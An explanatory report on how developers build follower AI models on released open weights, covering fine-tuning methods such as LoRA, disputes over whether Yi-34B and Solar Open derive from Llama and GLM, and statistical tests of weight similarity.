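# Follower AI models built on leading developers' released open weights

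## What it means to build on a released model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Few organisations can afford to train a large language model from scratch. Many more take a published one and adapt it to a language it handles badly, to programming, or to a cheaper computer. In 2023 the usual starting point was Llama, the model family of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, reports that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama. Adoption now goes mostly in the other direction. Singapore's national AI programme has chosen Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the base for its flagship model, and American companies are adopting Chinese models too. In this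 report, a leader is a developer whose release others build on, whatever its country, and a follower is a developer that builds on that release.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by large tables of other numbers, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in these tables are the model's weights. The largest model in the Qwen3 family has 235 billion of them, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, has about a trillion. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how large the tables are, and which operations it performs in what order. Two models with the same architecture can behave very differently because their weights differ.

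*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. A user of a closed model can only enter text and read the output. Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracked downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. If a leader stops releasing models, a follower can still alter the one it has downloaded, but it cannot rerun the leader's training to make a newer one because it lacks the inputs to that training.

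### Why a download saves so much

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for large general-purpose models. Post-training then shapes the model for use. It includes supervised training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success as judged by human ratings or automatic checks.

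*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the resources used to build Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight version took 1,050,287 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour), and intermediate stages shared by all its variants took roughly 70,000 more. Turning that base into a chat model that follows instructions took another 7,128 GPU-hours, while turning it into a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers, took 96,561. A developer who downloads the base skips more than a million GPU-hours of training that the leader has already paid for, and copying the file costs almost nothing.

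Final runs are only part of the compute a follower uses, though. Experiments and failed runs made up 82% of Olmo 3's compute, and more than 91% in every post-training stage. If that ratio holds elsewhere, a follower's post-training takes more than ten times the compute of its final run. The share of compute saved by skipping pretraining may also be shrinking. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from about 20% to about 28%. The models were tiny by commercial standards, so the direction of the trend is more informative than the percentages.

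### Four degrees of dependence

Followers can build on a released model in several ways, listed here from least to most reliant on the leader's weights: (1) copying the architecture and training new weights from scratch, (2) continuing to pretrain the released weights on new text, (3) fine-tuning them, and (4) repackaging, compressing or merging them with little or no training. Each step down the list also costs the follower less.

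A follower that copies an architecture receives a tested design and, usually, existing software that already runs it. It must still supply the data, chips and engineers and carry out every stage of training. The Chinese startup 01.AI took this route with Yi-34B, whose architecture follows Llama's. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser case, a model with 16 billion weights from the Italian firm Engineering Group. The model takes parts of its design from Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and its tokenizer draws on the one from the French company Mistral. The whole job took about 250,000 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of €500,000. Pretraining, which was still necessary despite the borrowed design, took about 235,000 of those hours, and post-training took about 4,000. EngGPT2 is not a derivative model, because it does not inherit another model's weights.

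*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) shows how much released weights can add. It compares two training runs that used the architecture of TinyLlama, a small open model with about a billion weights. The first started from fresh weights, trained on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese, and scored 11.7 on a Portuguese benchmark. The second started from TinyLlama's released weights, which had been trained mainly on English text, continued pretraining in Portuguese, and scored 27.1. The second run had a head start because someone else had already paid to train its weights on a large English corpus, and followers build on released weights to get that advantage.

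In continued pretraining, the follower starts with everything the base model has learned and supplies a large new body of text and substantial computing power. The text is usually in one language or one field, often programming. Composer 2, for example, is an American coding model that started from a Chinese base.

Followers often enlarge the model's vocabulary first. A tokenizer fitted to English splits Nepali into many small fragments, so the same text takes more tokens and more computation to process. New tokens have no learned weights, so the follower trains those before the rest of the model. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on machine translation for 1,600 languages, describes one procedure. The first 10,000 steps, on 80 GPUs, train only the table that turns tokens into numbers and the layer that turns numbers back into tokens. The whole model then trains for up to 50,000 steps on 256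 GPUs. Enlarging the vocabulary is optional and can make the model worse. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) describes a test on two models, using a gigabyte of Nepali and a gigabyte of English. In both cases, the version that continued pretraining with its old vocabulary predicted unseen Nepali better than the versions with added tokens. Every Llama version in the test also ended slightly worse at English than the base model, even though the training data included English.

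Fine-tuning starts from a model that is nearly or already fit for use. The follower gets the model's general abilities and supplies a comparatively small set of examples, or of tasks with checkable answers. This can take very little compute. One round of instruction tuning for the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights took 167 GPU-hours. But fine-tuning cannot easily add knowledge that the base model never had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that filtering biohazard-related text out of a model's pretraining data made it over ten times more resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning than safeguards added after pretraining did. The researchers wanted that resistance, but for an ordinary follower it means that the leader's choice of data, which the follower usually cannot see, sets limits that a small fine-tune may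 not shift.

### Low-rank adaptation

One popular method of fine-tuning leaves the base weights untouched. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, called it low-rank adaptation. Take one table of weights, W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning changes all d × k numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin tables instead: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the follower picks. The adapted table is

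W' = W + BA

B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base when training begins. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, which acts much like a learning rate. The follower trains r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 as its example, which would halve that count.

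LoRA assumes that the change a task requires is much simpler than the model it changes. Tests by Hu and colleagues supported this. On a standard set of language tasks, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 91.3 when they trained 4.7 million numbers with LoRA, against 91.1 when they trained all its weights. On GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that records the adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training ran only about a quarter faster, because every example still has to pass through the whole base model.

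The 35-megabyte file is useless without the 350-gigabyte base model it modifies. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 that share one base would take about 354 gigabytes of storage, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. If a leader deletes the base model, a newcomer who finds only the small file cannot run the adapted model. A follower can guard against this by adding the update BA to the base weights W once and storing the sum, which is an ordinary complete model.

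### Repackaging, compressing and merging

A follower at the fourth degree receives a finished model and supplies conversion work, storage and perhaps some testing. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, with some loss of accuracy. Merging combines the weights of models with the same shape, often by averaging them. The Olmo 3 developers, for instance, ran one training stage twice at different learning rates and merged the results. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries on Hugging Face that quantize, fine-tune and repackage the major base models for end users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that none of this requires the original developer's cooperation or even knowledge.

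Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Unlike building on a released model, it doesn't require access to the other model's weights. A developer can combine the two methods, as DeepSeek did when it used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models built on Qwen and Llama.

### Three meanings of withdrawal

"Withdrawing" a model can mean three things. A developer can delete weights it has already published, or it can leave them up and stop releasing new ones. A developer or a government can also bar some users through a licence or a law.

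Taking down a released model does little to stop anyone who already has the file. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off one customer or all of them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). By contrast, once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot switch off those copies, monitor or rate-limit their use, or update their safeguards. Followers also redistribute what they download, so a latecomer may still find a copy after the leader has taken down the original.

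Licences constrain a follower only if it respects them, and they can change from one release to the next. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Alibaba limited two sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research use in 2024, then released the more capable Qwen3 in 2025 under Apache 2.0, which allows broad use, modification and redistribution. A stricter licence on later models would not change the terms for Qwen3, because Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for what it already covers.

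A law can go further and forbid people to share, sell or use a model they already hold, though this would be hard to enforce against a file on a private machine. On 16 October 2026, for example, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access to such models through an online interface. Less than a week later, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. So far, this looks more like a permit system than a ban.

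If leading developers stop releasing weights, the copies that followers already hold still run as before. Followers can continue to fine-tune them and can connect them to databases of recent facts, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a way to keep a large model up to date without repeating the full pretraining. But the copies become outdated as newer models appear. Longpre and colleagues observe that a better or more efficient model typically appears well within a year. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and said the gap had been shortening. The faster other models improve, the sooner a follower that keeps its last base model falls outside that range.

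If a leader stopped releasing models, the effect on followers would depend on how they use them. Followers that only repackage the models would have nothing new to offer. Those that fine-tune or continue pretraining could still improve on the last release, but for the next generation they would have to use another leader's release or pay for pretraining themselves. Followers that copy architectures already pay for their own pretraining, so they would miss only the newest designs.

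Once new releases stop, followers may fall behind for years because they cannot pretrain a competitive base, or they may lose a few months while they switch to another leader's model or train their own. The evidence therefore has to show which of these happens.

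## What company records show about early Chinese models and Llama

In 2023 and 2024, newspapers, investors and officials often described Chinese models in general as built on Llama. The developers' own papers, model cards, code repositories and interviews show that some developers continued training Meta's weights. Several of the best-known companies copied much or all of Llama's architecture but said they trained new weights from scratch.

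### A model that inherited Llama's weights

Meta trained the first Llama on about 1.4 trillion tokens of mostly English text and released it in February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) describes how the Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project adapted Llama to Chinese through continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

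Cui and colleagues began by expanding Llama's vocabulary. Its 32,000 tokens covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and the tokenizer split every other character into three or four single-byte tokens. This made Chinese text slow to process. The same byte tokens also stood for parts of other scripts, which made it hard for the model to learn what they meant in Chinese. Cui and colleagues trained a separate Chinese tokenizer with 20,000 entries and merged it with Llama's, for a total of 49,953 tokens after removing duplicates. They added rows for the new tokens at the end of the model's vocabulary tables and left Meta's rows in place. This cut a 28-character test sentence from 35 tokens to 16.

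The further pretraining was modest. It used 20 gigabytes of Chinese text for the basic models and 120 gigabytes for the "Plus" models, in a single pass, on at most 48 A40 graphics cards. Cui and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, mostly at rank 8, and trained the vocabulary tables in full. Depending on the model, they trained between 2% and 6% of the parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on two to four million instructions and answers to make chat models called Chinese Alpaca. Some of those examples came from ChatGPT, so the chat models drew on OpenAI's work as well as Meta's.

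C-Eval is a Chinese exam of nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, where guessing scores 25. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original 13-billion-weight Llama scored 29.6 and the version with added Chinese pretraining scored 33.7. Pretraining on six times as much Chinese text did not raise the score further (33.3), and the 7-billion-weight model gained nothing. Instruction tuning helped much more. Without worked examples, the 13-billion-weight Chinese Alpaca Plus scored 41.5, against 28.5 for the original Llama. ChatGPT scored 54.4.

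Some of the models' abilities seem to have come directly from Meta's training. The 33-billion-weight Chinese Alpaca was trained on far less Chinese text than the 13-billion-weight Plus model, but it scored 84.0 on coding, compared with 67.5 for the Plus model. Cui and colleagues suggest that Llama's coding and reasoning skills carried over because they depend relatively little on language. Their conjecture rests on a 200-question test that GPT-4 graded and they checked by hand.

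When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Cui and colleagues moved their project to it and kept most of their settings. Their 7-billion-weight chat model scored 40.3 on C-Eval, up from 36.4 for the best earlier version of that size. If Meta had stopped after the first Llama, the team could have kept adding Chinese text, but their results suggest this would have helped little.

### Yi-34B and the two renamed tensors

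The best-known dispute concerned a model that, according to its developer, did not use Llama's weights. On 2 November 2023 the Beijing startup 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, published Yi-6B and Yi-34B. Soon afterwards a Hugging Face user posting as ehartford thanked the team and pointed out that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors, the named tables of numbers in a model file. Programs written for Llama look for particular tensor names, so the user asked 01.AI to change the names back so that existing tools would work.

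Another participant in the thread compared the code for loading the two models and found that Yi's "ln1" and "ln2" corresponded to two of Llama's normalisation tables. The participant saw no change to the architecture apart from the names. The tokenizer was new, with a vocabulary twice the size of Llama's.

Richard Lin, the Yi team's open source director, agreed and apologised. He wrote that the developers had renamed parts of the code during training experiments and forgotten to change the names back before release. Nobody disputed the technical facts, but the company's other statements that week differed in emphasis. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*, 01.AI said it had made the change to "fully test" the model and had not meant to mask its source. TechNode reported that the company had told Chinese outlets that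 Yi's design followed the proven structure of GPT. The quoted part of that statement did not mention Llama. These accounts are consistent with an honest mistake, but also with a reluctance to credit Meta.

One participant in the thread also argued that Meta's Llama 2 licence covers its model code as well as its weights. On that reading, publishing Yi in Llama's format would make it a derivative work, bound by the clause that requires services with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. A Hugging Face developer replied that Meta's licence does not cover Hugging Face's own implementation of Llama, which most people use to run such models. If that is right, a leading developer cannot use a licence on its weights to stop others with independent code from copying its design. *Yi* (2024), 01.AI's technical report, says the model's code is based on Llama's implementation but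 does not specify who wrote that implementation.

Three months later, Mozur, Liu and Metz (2024) wrote in the New York Times article *China’s Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist* that some of 01.AI's technology came from Llama and that the startup had then trained its system on new data to make it more powerful. Most readers would take that to mean that 01.AI had continued pretraining Meta's weights. Lee said in an emailed reply, printed in the same article, that 01.AI had built on Llama "like most other A.I. companies" and had trained its model from scratch with its own data and algorithms. He evidently used "built on" to mean sharing an architecture.

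### Where Llama's architecture came from

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and publishes open models, responded that the Times had misread the Hugging Face thread. It argued that nearly all large language models use the same building blocks. It also went through each one that distinguishes Llama 2 from the transformer, the network design Google researchers published in 2017, and argued that Meta had invented none of them.

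The first is SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer of Google Brain introduced in 2020. In every layer, a transformer expands each token's list of h numbers into a longer list, applies a simple function to it and shrinks it again. The 2017 design does this with two tables and a longer list of 4h numbers. SwiGLU uses three tables and multiplies two expanded versions of the list together, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. To keep the number of weights the same, developers shorten the expanded list to 8h/3, since

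2 × h × 4h = 3 × h × (8h/3) = 8h²

Researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology introduced rotary position embeddings in 2021. Transformers need a way to represent word order, and this method does so by rotating the numbers used to compare tokens. The angle depends on each token's position, so the match between two tokens reflects how far apart they are. EleutherAI helped popularise the technique in the West.

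Pre-norm means rescaling a layer's numbers before each operation rather than after, which makes training steadier. Several groups proposed it, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia. EleutherAI adds that the 2017 transformer's creators had used it too, but described it inconsistently.

Google Research introduced grouped-query attention in 2023. In attention, a model compares each token's "query" with the "keys" of earlier tokens to decide how much of their "values" to mix in. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and must keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory as it writes. Shazeer had proposed in 2019 that all heads share one set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. Yi-34B has 56 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set, and the keys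 and values take a seventh of the memory they would need if every head had its own.

Meta did not release Llama 2's training text, training code or training infrastructure, which are harder to replace than what it released. It described the text only as a new mix of publicly available sources that excluded data from Meta's own products. It did publish a file that defines the architecture, so that others can load the weights.

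### How far the rebuttal goes

EleutherAI has the stronger argument on the main point. According to *Yi*, 01.AI pretrained on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, filtered and deduplicated with its own system. In *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, the front page of its code repository, the company acknowledges that Yi has the same architecture as Llama but says it is not a derivative because it does not use Llama's weights. If this is true, Yi-34B belongs with the models that copy an architecture, and Meta's releases did not save 01.AI the cost of pretraining.

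Yi's architecture is close to a plain copy of Llama's. 01.AI lists three modifications from Llama: grouped-query attention, SwiGLU and an adjusted form of rotary embeddings. But Llama already had SwiGLU and rotary embeddings, as Cui and colleagues note, and the largest Llama 2 model already had grouped-query attention. The remaining differences are that Yi uses grouped-query attention in a smaller model and changes a setting in the rotary embeddings to handle longer texts. 01.AI does not claim otherwise in the body of its report, where it attributes Yi's performance mainly to data quality.

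EleutherAI goes a little too far, I think one can fairly say, when it concludes that Llama gave 01.AI nothing previously out of reach.

The individual ideas were public, but someone still had to choose among them and show that the combination trains reliably at scale. On its repository page, 01.AI credits Llama with doing this, citing its stability and "reliable convergence", and thanks the Llama community for reducing the work of building from scratch. This probably did not save much work, because 01.AI also describes running extensive architectural experiments of its own before settling on the standard design. Llama's format also helped, because a model that uses it runs immediately on software that other people maintain.

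01.AI could still have used Llama's design if the weights had been deleted, because the design was in published papers and in code that others had already rewritten.

EleutherAI takes no position on the wider competition between the United States and China. The Times article did not rely on Yi alone. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital, told its reporters that the models Chinese companies built from scratch "aren't very good" and that many companies therefore used fine-tuned Western ones. The Yi case cannot show whether this was common.

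### Qwen and Baichuan

The first Qwen and Baichuan reports, both from September 2023, are relevant to Xiao's remark about quality. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) say openly that Alibaba adopted Llama's approach. Their list of modifications, like 01.AI's, includes several things that Llama already had, such as rotary embeddings and SwiGLU. They departed more clearly from Llama by adding extra constants, called biases, to the attention step. For their tokenizer, they added Chinese words and characters to a vocabulary that OpenAI had published. Alibaba trained its own weights, using 3 trillion tokens for the 14-billion-weight model.

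*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes its design as a modified transformer and does not name Llama as the template, though it praises Llama's openness and the design uses several of the same components. The startup Baichuan trained the models on 2.6 trillion tokens with 1,024 Nvidia A800 chips. Its 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight models track word order by different methods, and in early experiments the choice made no significant difference to performance. That supports EleutherAI's view that architecture explains little of the difference between models.

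| Model | Starting weights | Pretraining text the follower supplied | Vocabulary | What it took from a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-13B | Llama | 120 GB, with added Chinese | 49,953, extended from Llama's | Weights, through continued pretraining |
| Qwen-14B | New | 3.0 trillion tokens | About 152,000, extended from OpenAI's | Most of Llama's architecture |
| Baichuan 2-13B | New | 2.6 trillion tokens | 125,696, its own | Components also found in Llama |
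| Yi-34B | New | 3.1 trillion tokens | 64,000, its own | Llama's architecture, almost unchanged |

At three bytes per character, 120 gigabytes of Chinese is at most 40 billion characters, a tiny fraction of what the three companies used. The difference shows in Baichuan's tests, where the 13-billion-weight Chinese Alpaca Plus scored 38.8 on C-Eval, while the first Baichuan model of that size scored 52.4 and Baichuan 2 scored 58.1. Adapting Llama to make Chinese Alpaca Plus also lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 20.6 to 12.0.

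Baichuan ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the outcome. Scores also differ between reports. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights gets 35.8 on C-Eval in Baichuan's table and 41.4 in Alibaba's. But the gap between the models trained from scratch and the adapted Llama is much wider than that. By late 2023, a Chinese company with a thousand good chips could get better results in Chinese by training a model from scratch than a small team could by adapting Llama. Xiao's remark was wrong about these companies, though it may have been right about many smaller ones.

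### Liang Wenfeng on copying Llama's structure

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave an interview to the Chinese business publication Waves, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated. He said that using Llama's structure was reasonable for a company that wanted to launch products quickly, but that DeepSeek was aiming at artificial general intelligence and needed designs that got more from limited resources. Later accounts sometimes credit Liang with the statement that Chinese companies directly copy Llama's architecture, but that was the interviewer's premise.

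Liang also estimated that Llama's structure was two generations behind the international frontier in training efficiency and running cost. For Chinese models in general, Liang guessed that weaker designs and training methods doubled the computing power needed for a given result, and less efficient use of data doubled it again, to four times as much. These are one competitor's rough figures, though DeepSeek's prices gave them some support. Its V2 model of May 2024 used a new form of attention that, according to the interviewers, cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual method's. V2 cost about a seventh as much to run as Llama 3 with 70 billion weights.

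If Liang was right, followers that copied Llama's architecture also inherited its inefficiencies, and losing access to new Llama designs might have pushed some of them towards better ones. But few Chinese startups could have afforded DeepSeek's experiment with the new attention method, which Liang said took a team months to get working. DeepSeek had money from its parent, a hedge fund, and by its own account about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

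### What the premier was told

Chinese officials heard directly about the reliance on Llama in March 2024, when Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research organisation. State television broadcast part of a slide presentation there. The South China Morning Post reported that, according to the slides, most Chinese large language models were built on Llama and China had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" in the field. Another complaint in the slides was that dozens of incompatible domestic chips made training models with 100 billion weights very unstable.

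The broadcast did not identify the presentation's author, but the slides carried the logo of Zhipu AI, a startup that had built its own model of that size. Later coverage omitted this detail, and *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024) credited the warning to researchers at the academy. Zhipu had reason to stress how much its rivals depended on Meta. The newspaper's account of the slides gives no count and does not define "built on".

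The claim could still be true. China had more than 200 large language models on the market at the time, and most could have been small companies' fine-tuned versions of Llama, while the few most important ones had their own weights.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek soon used Llama's weights too, for a limited purpose. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. The model card lists its base as DeepSeek-V3-Base, the company's own pretrained model. DeepSeek released six much smaller models alongside R1 for people who could not run the large one. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), four of these were based on models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and two on Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion.

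DeepSeek had R1 produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned each base model on them two or three times, which comes to 25,000 to 37,500 steps at 64 examples per step. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek found that these distilled models did better than small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

The base models' licences carried over with their weights. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B* reproduces a model card that lists the Qwen base models as originally released under Apache 2.0 and the Llama base models under Meta's own licences.

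DeepSeek clearly could pretrain its own models, so it used other companies' small models for convenience. If Meta had withdrawn Llama beforehand, four of the six models would have been unaffected. Qwen could probably have supplied a base for the other two, although the set had no Qwen model as large as the 70-billion-weight one. Alibaba had been borrowing Llama's architecture sixteen months earlier, but now more of the six models started from its Qwen weights than from Llama's, an early sign of the rise in Qwen derivatives.

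### 01.AI stops competing on pretraining

01.AI became more dependent on others over time, while DeepSeek became less so. In early January 2025 a rumour spread that 01.AI had sold its pretraining and infrastructure teams to Alibaba, which Lee denied. The next day he discussed the company's restructuring in an interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, published in English as KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. Staff who trained the largest models had joined a laboratory that 01.AI ran jointly with Alibaba Cloud. Lee called 2025 a decisive year for commercialisation.

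TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025) reports that in January Lee said 01.AI would stop pretraining models with a trillion weights and concentrate on smaller, faster ones. This announcement was narrower than some later accounts of it, because it left room for pretraining on a smaller scale. By March the company had stopped training its own large models and relied entirely on DeepSeek's, The Decoder reported from an interview Lee gave to the South China Morning Post. Lee said it had become imperative to embrace DeepSeek "as our primary bet". *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption* (2025) describes the platform 01.AI launched that month to install customised DeepSeek models for businesses. The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* reports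 that 01.AI now fine-tunes open-weight models for companies and plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027.

01.AI paid for its own pretraining in 2023, but less than two years later it was fine-tuning and repackaging another developer's weights. The timing and Lee's explanation suggest that DeepSeek's release was a large part of the reason, though Lee had begun to retreat from pretraining before R1 came out, and investors in both countries were already turning away from costly base models. This change affects any estimate of what withdrawing open weights would do. In 2023, 01.AI could have continued without Llama. If DeepSeek stopped releasing models now, 01.AI could switch to another open model, but to resume pretraining it would have to rebuild a team it has given up.

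### What company records can hide

A technical report describes the model a company released and need not mention earlier training runs. Outsiders usually cannot check a claim that a model was trained "from scratch". Baichuan offered more evidence than most companies by committing to release copies of its models saved at intervals during training, from 200 billion tokens onwards. Anyone can examine those copies for signs of earlier training.

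Other borrowing leaves little trace in a model's files. Names are easy to change, as the Yi case showed, and a list of "modifications" can include features the original already had. Cui and colleagues mentioned that some of their training examples came from ChatGPT, but a company could leave out such a detail.

Published reports also probably make Chinese AI of this period look more independent than it was, because companies that pretrain their own models have more reason to publish papers than those that quietly fine-tune someone else's. Where a developer has published its weights, outsiders can check its claims about the model's origins by using statistical tests to compare the weights directly with Llama's.

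## Testing weights to see whether one model descends from another

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who has the suspected base model's weights can check whether one came from the other. The quickest way is to compare their configuration files, which record each model's architecture and vocabulary size. A match is weak evidence of descent, because the newer model's developer may have copied the architecture without the weights, as 01.AI says it did with Yi-34B.

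A mismatch does not rule out descent either, because a developer can change a model's shape while reusing its weights. Meta made its smallest Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1, which means cutting out some of its layers and units. Alibaba enlarged a model through a method called upcycling, turning an ordinary model with 1.8 billion weights into a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative sub-networks in each layer and uses only a few for each token.

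Tokenizers are no more conclusive. Alibaba built Qwen's vocabulary by extending one that OpenAI had published, but it trained Qwen's weights itself. A follower can also hide its use of a downloaded model by replacing the vocabulary with a newly trained one.

### Comparing the numbers

Better evidence comes from the weights themselves. An investigator writes out the same table from each model as one long list of numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

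cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Developers start training from random numbers that average zero, so tables from two unrelated models should score close to 0. If a list of d weights is scaled to length 1, the squares of its entries add up to 1 and average 1/d. Its cosine with an unrelated list behaves like one of those entries, so the typical size is 1/√d. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights, which gives a standard deviation of 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. A score of 0.01 would be about 41 standard deviations from zero.

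Descendants score far higher than that. If later training adds random changes n times as large as the original weights, the cosine falls to 1/√(1 + n²), which is 0.995 for n = 0.1 and 0.707 for n = 1. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, measured the same values when they added noise to a Qwen3 model and a Llama 3.2 model. Noise as large as the weights ruined both models. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 26.0% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%. Adding enough noise to hide a model's origin would therefore ruin the model.

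A developer can disguise a model's origin better by reordering the units inside its layers. These units have no natural order, so shuffling the rows of one weight table and then shuffling the columns of the next to match leaves the model's output unchanged, but reduces its cosine similarity with the original to almost zero.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

The 1/√d rule holds only for weights that average zero, and some do not. Normalization layers hold one multiplier for each of a token's numbers. These multipliers start at 1 and mostly stay positive. For two unrelated lists with average m and standard deviation s, the expected cosine is about

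m² / (m² + s²)

With m = 0.5 and s = 0.1, that is 0.96, although the lists share nothing except being mostly positive.

This effect caused a dispute in South Korea in January 2026. The Korean company Upstage had entered its model Solar Open in the government's programme to develop sovereign models, which Korean developers were supposed to build themselves. The *Solar Open* model card describes a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion weights, "trained entirely from scratch" on 19.7 trillion tokens. Another Korean company, Sionic AI, argued in an analysis on GitHub that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, citing a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' normalization weights.

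Sionic AI then rechecked its own evidence in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It subtracted each list's average before comparing the lists, which turns cosine similarity into Pearson correlation. It also ran two control comparisons, one with INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model whose lists are also 4,096 numbers long.

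| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 (0.99 in the closest layer) | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Correlations between unrelated lists of 4,096 random numbers have a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so the correlation between Solar and GLM is about what two unrelated models would produce. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. The average correlation was 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for layers in different positions. If Solar had inherited GLM's layers in order, layers in the same position should have been noticeably more correlated than the rest.

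Sionic AI, the accuser, withdrew its main evidence but did not certify Solar as independent. Normalization weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model, and Sionic AI called for tests on the rest. The code that runs Solar Open in Hugging Face's library reuses many components written for Zhipu's GLM-4 models. This shared design would explain matching weight shapes. The evidence does not refute Upstage's claim that it trained its own weights.

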